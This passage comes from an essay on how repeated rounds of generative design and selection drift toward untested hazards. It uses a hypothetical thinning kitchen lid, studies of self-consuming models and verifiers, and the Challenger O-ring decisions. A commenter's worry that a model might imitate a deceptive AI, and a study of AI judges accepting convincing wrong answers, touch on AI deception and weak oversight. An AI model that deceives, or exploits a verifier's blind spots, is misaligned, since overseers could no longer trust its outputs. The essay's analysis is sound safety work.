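An upper bound of 1 on the probability of a dangerous design is not evidence of harm, because every probability is at most 1. The risk depends on how dangerous designs rank by score. If they tend to score badly, selection removes them, but if danger is unrelated to the score, their share stays at one in a million after any number of rounds.

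The lids are at the other extreme, because the dangerous ones are the thinnest and rank highest. About one original lid in a billion is 2.5 mm or thinner. Six rounds of choosing the top tenth raise that share to one in a thousand, and nine rounds raise it to about 99%. At each stage the actual risk equals the limit, *c*/*q*. A manufacturer who doesn't know about the hazard can't tell which of these cases applies.

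### Whether later rounds can be safer

Demski also sketched a reply to his own objection. Each round might improve the scoring rule and the trusted distribution that the next round uses. The system would then get better at recognizing catastrophes, and could avoid dangers that earlier rounds had only hedged against by not optimizing too hard. If the risk fell fast enough from one round to the next, the total risk could stay negligible however long the process ran.

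The total risk is easy to calculate if the risk falls by a constant factor each round. For example, if the first round carries a risk of one in 100,000 and every later round carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds two in 100,000. Demski suggests halving as a possible requirement, but says he has not worked out how the risks accumulate. He could not show that improvements in the scoring rule and the trusted distribution would reduce the probability of catastrophe by enough.

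Demski also doubted the scheme because it has no outside check to correct errors, so one badly chosen scoring rule can lead to a bad system, which then supplies a bad rule to the next round. Requiring each round to improve on the last might help, and the process could stop when it found no safe improvement. But the earlier systems would have to judge whether the risk had fallen, and Demski notes that a single bad risk assessment in the chain could itself be catastrophic. In a later comment, he adds that anyone relying on a series of "it's probably fine" arguments should carefully count how many they use.

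His reply may work for some loops, but it needs each round to bring new knowledge about hazards, not just better scores. Each round of the lid loop improves the weight but adds no knowledge about cracking. The risk there grows about tenfold with each choice of the top tenth, but Demski's argument needs it to shrink.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* saw a possible advantage in a gradual approach. Asking a model for the work of the world's best biologist on their best day might push it toward imitating something other than a human, such as a deceptive AI. A developer could instead ask for fairly good biology and feed the outputs back, so that what counts as "fairly good" drifts upward over time. The commenter did not know whether this would be safer. The author thought it better than asking for superhuman work directly, but found it entirely plausible that a continuous path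 leads from an average human to a very dangerous model. The lids follow a path of that kind, going from 4.0 mm to 2.5 mm without a sudden jump.

### Where the equivalence breaks

The equivalence between many rounds and one search assumes a fixed reward and exact refitting. Real loops meet neither condition fully.

New measurements change the reward, usually for the better. A loop can use them to correct its predictor as it runs, as Antoniuk and colleagues' loop did, so many rounds can do much better than one strong search on the properties being measured. For an unmeasured property, treating many cautious rounds as equivalent to one strong search remains a fair guide.

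Changing the objective between rounds changes the direction of the drift. If round *s* uses reward *r*ₛ, the exponents add, so *t* rounds are equivalent to one optimization of the average reward with a penalty of 1/*t*. Opposite objectives therefore cancel, as they did for the moving average.

The rewards may also depend on what the loop has already produced. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models selectors whose preferences shift toward whatever the generator currently makes. It proves that, with no original data in the training mix, the loop has many possible end points, one for each item. If an item starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the selectors' preferences, it takes over completely. The end point then depends on where the loop started, and no fixed reward describes selection across all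 the rounds.

Their experiment supports this only partly. With selectors who initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes in generated CIFAR-10 images rose from about 10% to over 95% within 20 rounds. With selectors who preferred cats, cats came to dominate. But the preferences favoured a single class from the start and moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output per round, so a fixed preference for airplanes would probably have given nearly the same result. Wei and colleagues report that varying the rate of adaptation mainly changes how fast preferences drift, and that one class still comes to dominate.

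Imperfect refitting can slow the loop. In the exact model, selection as strong as in that experiment would raise airplanes from 10% to 94% of the output in one round. The real system needed many rounds, probably because it kept half of its 10,000 candidates each time and trained only briefly on them. Estimating drift from the number of rounds with the exact formula can therefore overstate it by a lot.

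Approximate refitting can also take the loop to designs that exact refitting would never reach. Suppose the manufacturer has 100 original lids and its "generator" only copies them. The thinnest of 100 is typically about 3.37 mm, and selection can at most fill the pool with copies of that lid. A bell curve fitted to the same 100 lids gives some probability to every thickness, including 2.5 mm, which none of the originals came near. When the manufacturer selects from the curve and fits it again, the new model produces thinner lids that no earlier model had made in noticeable numbers. The best region the first model could reach therefore depends partly on the choice of curve, and the curve is a guess for thicknesses with no examples.

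A more complicated generator also has to interpolate between its examples and extrapolate beyond them, though in ways that are harder to predict. Ferbach and colleagues' theory for selected outputs assumes a generator that can represent any distribution, so we can't use it to predict where this leads.

### Noisy and manipulated selection

Human selectors disagree with one another and with themselves. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random differences in taste to the *K*-choice model and proves that the loop still converges. But if the model trains only on selected outputs, the result is unstable, and small changes in the reward can lead to a completely different end point. Mixing in a fixed reference distribution restores stability under certain conditions.

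Repetition magnifies any constant advantage. If two designs start out equally common and one has 0.1 more reward, the odds in its favour after a hundred rounds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to one. A slight bias in the scales that weigh the lids, or a slight preference among reviewers for one handle, could decide what the pool eventually looks like.

Noise can also systematically favour the wrong designs. The large-*K* version of Zhao and colleagues' model favours designs by the average of the *exponential* of their scores, which gives high scores more weight than low ones. If two lids have the same average score but the ratings of one scatter with a standard deviation of 1, the scatter helps that lid as much as half a unit of extra reward would. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* finds a related problem with noisy scores: keeping the top percentage optimizes a quantile of the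 scores rather than their expected value. It proposes a variant of the method that optimizes the expected value. A preference for erratic test results is worrying for a product that can hurt people, because inconsistency may be a warning sign.

Deliberate manipulation can make the loop's results worse for genuine users. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, assume that some selectors follow a different reward from the genuine users. They prove that the outcome depends on the covariance between the two rewards, measured over the current model's output. If the rewards tend to rise together, the genuine reward still improves. If one tends to rise where the other falls, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the genuine reward may fall.

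In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the genuine users ranked the ten classes in a fixed order. With honest selection, the model produced more and more of the favourite class. Reversing the 20% of preference comparisons chosen to do the most damage led the model to produce mostly the least-liked classes. Reversing 20% at random did much less harm, and the model still produced a reasonable number of images from the favourite classes, although results varied considerably between runs. Adding real images pulled the output back toward the real data but did not restore progress toward what the users wanted.

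The covariance result does not depend on intent, so a test that consistently ranks the more dangerous of two designs higher by mistake has the same effect as deliberate sabotage. In the experiment, the same proportion of reversed comparisons had very different consequences, which suggests that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number.

### Selection by several standards

Ferbach and colleagues' collapse result concerns a single reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which each selection uses one of two rewards, the first with probability *q* and the other with probability 1 − *q*. (This *q* is unrelated to the quantilizer's.) The paper shows that the output settles into a stable mixture of two groups, one near the top of each reward, provided that the groups are distinct, each reward does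 little to promote the other's group, and the share of designs outside both groups shrinks every round. As the rewards become more separate, the groups' shares approach *q* and 1 − *q*. The final mixture is a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution, a formal notion of fair compromise from economics.

They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with rewards for different classes. They measured variety by the entropy of the class mix, which is 0 when there is only one class and 2.30 when ten classes are equally common.

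| Selection | Entropy of classes |
|---|---|
| One reward | 0.03 |
| Two rewards, 30:70 | 0.04 |
| Two rewards, 40:60 | 0.79 |
| Two rewards, 50:50 | 1.10 |
| Three rewards, equal | 1.36 |
| Five rewards, equal | 1.69 |

Balanced rewards clearly prevented collapse. The 30:70 result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a 30:70 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. The minority preference had almost no influence on the final output, which suggests that the experiment did not meet the theory's conditions very well. A manufacturer that gave safety 30% of the selections could not count on safety keeping a 30% share of the designs.

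If whole rounds alternate between two rewards, the exponents add up and the loop moves toward a compromise that scores well on the sum of the rewards. If the rewards instead alternate within each round, as in Falahati and colleagues' model, the designs can split into separate groups.

Suppose half the selections in every round reward light lids, and the other half reward heat retention, which favours thick lids just as strongly. After twelve rounds, the lids form two clusters, one centred near 2.5 mm and the other near 5.5 mm. The pool is more varied than the original and its average thickness is still 4.0 mm, so a manufacturer that tracked only the average would see no drift. But about a quarter of the lids would be thin enough to crack. Using several rewards can preserve variety, but each reward still pulls its own group of lids away from the original precedents.

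## What acceptance shows about a design's safety

When a generated lid joins the pool, it counts as a precedent just as the originals do. But the manufacturer knows much more about the originals, because years of use can reveal hazards that no one has written down. Suppose each of the 100 human-designed lids has been on sale for ten years. If one had tended to crack, customers would have complained and the company would have withdrawn it, even if nobody had thought of cracking beforehand.

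A generated lid has only been *accepted*, meaning that its design met the requirements of the acceptance test. A design is *shown safe in use* when enough people have used that same design for long enough that harm would probably have come to light.

Engineers who rely on service history set demanding conditions for it. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites the railway-signalling standard EN 50129. For its two strictest safety levels, the standard recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed records of even minor changes. The two-year minimum adds to the hours requirement because a thousand units could together run for a million hours in about six weeks. The records matter because a service history applies to the design that produced it, and a design loop changes the design every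 round.

### What enters the pool instead

A simulation shows that a design performs well under the physics programmed into it. For Fath Lipaei and colleagues' wings, that physics did not include structural failure. A program that calculates static stress would correctly pass a 2.4 mm lid, because the lid holds the pressure on its first day.

A learned predictor is less direct than a simulation or a measurement, since it estimates what either would have found. Fannjiang and Listgarten observe that researchers have often validated design methods while assuming that the predictor is always correct. Under that assumption, a method that exploits the predictor's mistakes looks just as good as one that finds better designs.

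A laboratory assay measures a real object, but under narrow conditions. *Generative machine learning for protein design* (2026), a review, describes designed proteins that researchers built into chimeric antigen receptors, the engineered sensors on immune cells used in some cancer therapies. Unwanted signalling, off-target activity and restricted access to the binding site limited their usefulness. A design loop that used only a binding assay could have added such proteins to its pool as successes. The review recommends checking whether improvements persist outside the assay that guided the search.

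Human review is the only one of these tests that can catch a hazard nobody has written down. *GEMS* (2026) describes a tool that lets chemists steer an evolutionary search for molecules, because they can judge qualities that are hard to put into a scoring function, such as synthetic feasibility and functional suitability. An experienced engineer might likewise reject a lid because it feels flimsy. But no reviewer can see a crack that will take five years to form. The sense that a lid is flimsy also comes from handling earlier lids, and an engineer who mostly handles recent ones may lose it.

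### Predictors that judge designs they helped to choose

A search tends to find the designs that its predictor overrates. Suppose a hundred lids are equally strong, and the predictor has no overall bias but makes errors that follow a bell curve. The lid with the highest predicted strength will, on average, look stronger than it is by 2.5 standard deviations of those errors. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with estimates of risk. An engineer who picks the boldest candidate that still looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk has been underestimated.

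The predictor's uncertainty estimates may not reveal this. Fannjiang and Listgarten warn that these estimates also become unreliable outside the training data. They define the *oracle gap* as the average difference, across the designs a search produces, between the true and predicted probability of meeting the specification. If the gap were 5 percentage points and the predicted pass rate were 95%, at least 90% of the designs would actually pass. But they say it is unclear how to estimate the gap, which depends on the true probabilities that the predictor was supposed to replace.

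Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call the underlying situation *feedback covariate shift*. In ordinary covariate shift, a predictor scores designs unlike its training data, but the training data had no influence on which designs those are, as when a manufacturer starts making lids for larger pots. With feedback, the training data also determine which designs the predictor scores. Suppose a faulty gauge makes one thin lid look strong. The predictor then overrates thin lids, so the search proposes more of the lids that the predictor gets wrong. In both kinds of shift, the relationship between a design and its measured property stays the same.

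Fannjiang and colleagues correct for this by adapting *conformal prediction*, a method that gives a set of plausible values instead of a single estimate. To build a 90% set, the method assumes each possible strength for the new lid in turn and compares the resulting prediction error with the errors for the old lids. It keeps a strength if the new lid's error is not among the largest tenth. This works only if the new lid is statistically interchangeable with the old ones, which a deliberately chosen lid is not. The corrected version gives more weight to old lids that the design procedure would have been likely to propose. It also accounts for how different data would have changed that procedure.

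The corrected sets contain the true value at least 90% of the time, for any predictor and any amount of training data. Fannjiang and colleagues tested this on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness other researchers had already measured. Coverage never exceeded 92.4%, so the sets were hardly larger than necessary. The sets grew as the search pushed harder for high predictions, and with little training data many covered the whole range of possible brightness. In a second problem, on virus shells for gene therapy, more than 17% of designs received an infinite set when the search pushed hardest. Predicted scores did not reflect this uncertainty. For red fluorescence, they kept rising as the search pushed harder, even after the chance that a design's whole set lay above a parent protein's brightness had begun to fall.

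The guarantee covers only the measured property, and it holds on average over possible training sets and designs rather than for each design. If the prediction sets contained the true value for 95% of ordinary designs but only 45% of the most extreme tenth, overall coverage would still be 90%. The method also requires the probability of each design under both the original sampling and the design procedure, and the original sampling must give some probability to every design that the search might propose.

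Repeated rounds also break an assumption of the 2022 proof, that the training data are independent draws from one distribution, because the loop adds its own designs to the data. Prinster and colleagues cite a 2024 extension to several rounds, but note that using the sets to decide which designs to make voids the guarantee. Yet the 2022 paper recommends using the sets to choose how aggressively to search. Prinster and colleagues' method restores a guarantee by limiting how much more probable any design can become than it was under a known safe reference. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) likewise finds that standard guarantees of this type do not directly apply when a system updates its policy every round and so shapes its future data.

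### How a filter's blind spot becomes the pool's

There is good evidence that filtering generated data helps. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show that even imperfect filters can prevent the decline that often follows when models train on generated data. In their theory, a filter keeps correct examples with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

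1/(1 + ψ/φ).

A filter that keeps every correct example and half the wrong ones can work with an error rate of up to two thirds, because the correct examples still outnumber the wrong ones after filtering. In an experiment on calculating the eigenvalues of matrices, a model trained on ten million unfiltered examples did worse than the model that had generated them, while a perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. But a more capable model isn't always a better filter. When Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 write news summaries, filtering them with Llama-2 itself worked better than filtering them with the stronger Llama-3.

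The condition on φ and ψ counts errors over the whole dataset, so it can hold even if one kind of error passes the filter every time. Repetition makes that kind of error important. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies *verifier-guided retraining*, in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains on what remains. Its theory concerns linear regression, where the model estimates a list of coefficients. The verifier has its own coefficients, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center", and it accepts an example if it is close enough to what those coefficients predict.

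Suppose the true value of a quantity is 90, and the verifier accepts anything from 80 to 120, a range centred on 100. If a model's outputs scatter around 90, the verifier rejects more low values than high ones, so the accepted values average more than 90. The next model starts from that higher average. This repeats until the outputs are centred on 100, where the verifier rejects equally from both sides. A first model centred on 84 would improve until it reached 90, then get worse, moving from 6 below the true value to 10 above it.

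Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from the knowledge center after *k* rounds is at most

ρ^(2*k*) · (the initial squared distance) + a noise term,

where ρ is less than 1 and the noise term vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up the process but doesn't change where it ends. In the first round, filtering can reduce random error by more than the verifier's bias adds, which explains the early gains. Unless the verifier is unbiased, those gains level off and may reverse.

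They also tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping only the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. With the strongest verifier, which was trained on all 60,000 real training images, the generator's score on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better) improved quickly and eventually reached 21.17. A generator trained on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or declined, and without a verifier, it became much worse.

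A second measure, based on how well the generator accounts for real digits it has not seen, gave a different result. In a 50-round version of the experiment, it improved until about rounds 10 to 15 and then got worse, ending near 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images (lower is again better). Meanwhile the digits kept getting sharper, because the verifier checked for realism. Yi and colleagues think the verifier also rejected too many of the digits that were harder to generate, which worsened the second measure because the verifier did not check for it.

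The gains also depended on the verifier having information that the generator lacked. When the first generator had already trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved image quality. The linear theory simplifies by assuming one true set of coefficients, whereas Yi and colleagues say that complex fields such as language may have no single true model. But the theory helps explain why the lid loop gains no information about cracking, since the strength test provides none.

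Exact verification does not fully solve this. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyse a verifier that measures every error correctly and accepts answers within a set tolerance. If the model's error is large compared with the random variation in its output, the verifier tends to accept cases the model already handles well, so the accepted data contain few examples that would correct the model. Over repeated rounds, the initial error shrinks geometrically if the tolerance is tight enough relative to that variation, but it cannot shrink quickly if the tolerance is loose.

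In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had language models solve school mathematics problems and asked another model to judge the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judge accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model, but 55% of those from a model 28 times as large, whose mistakes were more convincing. If design generators behave similarly, a fixed acceptance test may catch a smaller share of the bad designs as the generator improves.

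They then retrained a model on corrected versions of the solutions the judge had rejected. The judge's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, and the retraining damaged the model, so the changes from round to round may not be typical. But the gap between the estimated and true rates is too large to be a fluke of one run.

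A simulated classification task comes closer to a design loop because one version recycles accepted outputs as training data. After eight rounds, the true error was 30% with recycling and 25% without, while the verifier measured about 4.6% in both cases. The true error started at 33%, so the system still improved with recycling, but by less. Using four verifiers with independent blind spots cut the remaining error from 25% to 14%. But independence is hard to arrange when the hazard is unknown; for example, four different strength tests would all pass the same thin lid.

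### Harm that arrives late

Even a test that tracks designs in people's homes may be too slow for the loop. If a hazard takes five years to appear and each round takes a month, sixty rounds pass before the first warning.

Suppose the lid manufacturer keeps a fixed-size pool of 100 and adds twenty lids a month. At that rate, the 200 additions that make a 2.5 mm lid admissible take ten months, and the search reaches the 2.0 mm strength limit after fifteen months. If thin lids crack after five years of use, the first crack appears almost six years into the loop. By then nearly every lid in the pool is thin enough to crack, and the originals are gone. The manufacturer can withdraw the lid that cracked, but its closest precedents, which now define what is normal, have the same defect.

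The sales record would also look reassuring until the first lid cracked. If the company sold 10,000 thin lids a month for five years, customers would own 600,000 of them, with an average age of two and a half years. That is a combined 1.5 million years of use without a crack, even though every lid would eventually crack if people kept using it. Total years of use can't reveal a hazard that appears only with age if all the products are still too young to show it.

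The first warnings may not reach the manufacturer. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), a review of how engineers use expert judgment, notes that manufacturers' data on consumer products can stop when the warranty expires. If a product has a two-year warranty, the manufacturer might never record a crack that appears in the fifth year.

Slower rounds reduce the problem. If rounds were yearly, only five would pass before the first warning. The problem is also smaller for hazards that appear quickly. If a badly shaped handle burned people in the first week, the company could hear about it before the next monthly round.

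### What a clean record proves

Suppose that *n* people use the same lid for the same length of time and nobody is hurt. If each use independently causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, credits the "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong. In *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, Aronson writes that if 100 people have had no adverse reactions, the risk could still be up to 3%, and if 1,000 have had none, up to 0.3%.

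The bound depends on the amount of testing as well as the product's safety. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, caution that such conservative bounds may lead to poor decisions later. For example, a new lid with 1,000 clean trials has a bound of 0.3%, and an established lid with 300 has a bound of 1%. A manufacturer that compared only the bounds would prefer the new lid, even if there were other good reasons to trust the established one.

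The rule also assumes that the trials could have revealed the harm. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses the pessimistic possibility that a long run of successes occurs because the tests systematically miss the conditions in which the system fails. An assessor needs other evidence to rule this out. If 3,000 lids each survive an hour under pressure, the risk of failure in the first hour is probably below 0.1%, but the trials put no limit on the risk in the fifth year.

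In a design loop, each trial may also involve a different design. Suppose the manufacturer tries *n* designs once each, and their risks are *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. The chance of a clean record is then

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If *n* trials produce no failures, they support an upper bound of about 3/*n*, but only on the *average* risk of the designs already tried. The search picks the next design because it goes further in the favoured direction, so it isn't a random choice from those designs. If every lid from 4.0 mm down to 2.6 mm is safe, a lid of 2.5 mm could still fail every time, even after a hundred clean trials in that range.

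The same can happen when risk rises gradually. Suppose each design is ten times as risky as the one before, and the next has a 90% chance of causing harm. The earlier designs had risks of 9%, 0.9%, 0.09% and so on, which add up to 10%. So there was about a 90% chance that none of them would cause harm, even though the next one probably will. A similar question arises about the space shuttle's flight record before the Challenger accident.

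Combining old and new data can hide the effect of a design change even after it has begun to cause harm. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* notes that the more data engineers have on a previous system, the more slowly their estimate adjusts to the failure rate of the new one. If older lids failed in none of 10,000 trials and a new lid fails in 10 of its first 100, the combined failure rate is about 0.1%, although the new lid's own rate is 10%. The review recommends estimating how the change affects reliability, which it says only expert judgment can do.

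Old evidence can still count if there is reason to believe that the new case is no worse. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much it counts for a self-driving car that has operated safely through a winter and now faces summer conditions in the same city. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less.

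The car itself did not change between seasons. If every redesign of a lid reduced the value of its record by the same proportion, 1,000 clean trials would be worth about 120 after one redesign, 14 after two and 2 after three. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the proportion depends on the assessor's prior confidence and the amount of data. They may be too high for the lids, as nobody has grounds to be 90% confident that a thinner lid resists cracking at least as well as a thicker one.

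Aircraft makers can build confidence in stages because they keep the aircraft type the same. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that a new type might make only about a thousand test flights before certification, although its fleet may eventually make more than a hundred million flights. The test flights only have to justify the first six months of service with a few aircraft. If those months pass without failure, they help justify the next six with a larger fleet. A manufacturer that changes its lid design every month never accumulates such a record, because each new design starts with almost no history.

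## The Challenger O-rings and the normalization of deviance

Unlike the lid manufacturer, NASA had a long service record for nearly the same design. By January 1986 the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing anyone, and the joints in its solid-fuel boosters had changed little since the first flight. On the 25th flight one of those joints leaked, and seven people died. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was burning the joints' rubber seals. Each time new damage appeared, managers judged it largely by comparing it with damage they had already accepted.

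The fullest account of those decisions is *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter in the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission.

### A seal that hot gas was never supposed to reach

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. *Field joints* connected the cases, and another joint connected the last case to the nozzle. At every joint, two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster to close the gap. Putty separated the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the putty outward and compress the air behind it, and the air would then press the first ring, called the primary, into the gap. The secondary ring was a backup.

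Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, let alone burn them, so the original standard allowed no erosion.

Engineers had doubts about the joint before the shuttle first flew. In 1977 Thiokol tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Thiokol had predicted from its analysis that the joint would close under pressure, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, which loosened the rings when they had to seal. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos for his superior to sign, and the second, in January 1979, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable".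 The Commission found no reply to either.

NASA's paperwork on the backup ring was also inconsistent. In 1980 the agency classified the joint as "1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. According to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. Marshall removed the "R" in December 1982. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases, and some documents at Thiokol and Marshall continued to list the joint as 1R long afterwards.

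### The damage and the reasons for flying again

NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, so engineers could take the joints apart and measure the rings. *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, compares this damage with what managers said about it in the formal reviews before later launches. The table lists the main cases, with depths in inches and joint temperatures at launch. Soot means that hot gas had blown past a primary ring.

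| Flight | Date | °F | Damage | Reason given for flying again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nov 1981 | 70 | Field 0.053 | None; the next review did not discuss it |
| 10 | Feb 1984 | 57 | Field 0.040, nozzle 0.039 | Predicted maximum of 0.090; a ring had sealed with 0.095 missing |
| 12 | Aug 1984 | 70 | Field 0.028, nozzle 0.046; first soot | "Allowable" erosion |
| 15 | Jan 1985 | 53 | Field 0.038; soot in four joints; heat on a secondary ring | Limited exposure and redundancy |
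| 16 | Apr 1985 | 67 | Nozzle 0.068 | None on record |
| 17 | Apr 1985 | 75 | Nozzle 0.171; secondary ring 0.032 | Faulty leak test, since corrected |
| 20 | Aug 1985 | 76 | Nozzle 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 22 | Oct 1985 | 75 | Nozzle 0.075; soot in two field joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23 | Nov 1985 | 76 | Nozzle 0.039; soot | No anomalies reported to headquarters |
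| 24 | Jan 1986 | 58 | Field 0.004, nozzle 0.011; soot | No anomalies reported to headquarters |

Formal acceptance of O-ring erosion began after flight 10. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at about three times motor pressure. Headquarters approved the next flight based on that margin of roughly 5%, accepting that some erosion might occur. It also ordered a review of the seals but did not require that it be finished before the launch. Thiokol submitted its final response more than a year later.

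Some of the damage came from the procedure for checking the seals. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes directed jets of hot gas at the primary ring. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA both knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because it ensured that the joint really had passed its test.

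Flight 15 took off after an exceptional cold spell in Florida. For the first time, heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the joints, testified that the grease between the rings was as black as coal. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this damage more likely and that the next flight might suffer it too, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". By the time the matter reached headquarters nine days later, an 18-page analysis had shrunk to a single chart that left out temperature. The chart listed redundancy as one reason for accepting the risk, two years after NASA had officially stopped counting the joint as redundant.

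The worst damage came on flight 17, in warm weather. One primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, so only the secondary ring, which was also eroded, held back the gas. The primary ring's erosion was nearly twice the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, which Thiokol had by then lowered to 0.070. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the 0.090 limit applied only when the primary ring sealed. He concluded that the leak test had been too weak to reveal an unsealed ring, and raised the test pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the one for the field joint was suspect too.

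Mulloy also imposed a "launch constraint", which he waived for every later flight. He testified that the constraint required managers to check whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". After flight 17, that base included a ring that had failed completely. Flight 22 came back with nozzle erosion of 0.075 inches, the second deepest on record and more than the latest predicted maximum. Mulloy reported it as within accepted experience. He later agreed with a commissioner's suggestion that his criteria for flight had gone up as the damage did.

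The deepest field-joint erosion before the accident was on Flight 2. After that, the change was mainly in the kinds of damage that managers accepted, from a burnt primary ring to soot behind it, then heat on the backup ring, and finally a primary ring that did not seal. In the nozzle joints, the record depth rose from 0.039 inches to 0.046, 0.068 and then 0.171.

In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president for engineering that a similar failure in a field joint could cost lives, and in October Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" Flights continued while engineers worked on new designs. In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems, and Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing the O-ring problem although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed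 the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed and held a telephone conference with NASA managers that evening. The Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the discussion from testimony.

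The engineers had evidence that cold rubber responds too slowly. In a bench test the year before, Thiokol had squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart at about the rate at which the joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The secondary ring in a real joint was likely to seal only in about the first sixth of a second after ignition. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight.

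Someone pointed out that flight 22, at 75°F, also had soot behind its rings. Boisjoly replied that flight 15 had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He added that a limit of 53°F might mean waiting until April.

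Thiokol's team then left the call for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided in favour of launching, over the objections of Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson. The managers argued that a primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night the company tried to prove that the motor would fail and was unable to.

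The officials at the top of the launch chain did not hear about Thiokol's objections. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning with its joints at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight. According to Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer (2006), in *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*, hot gas leaked through a joint in the right booster, and about a minute into the flight a flame emerged and burned into the external fuel tank. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

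### Vaughan's account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident because she wanted a case of an organization that broke rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the Commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers", but she found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had consistently followed it. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she uses the term *normalization of deviance* for the process by which an organization comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable, and she describes a cycle with five steps.

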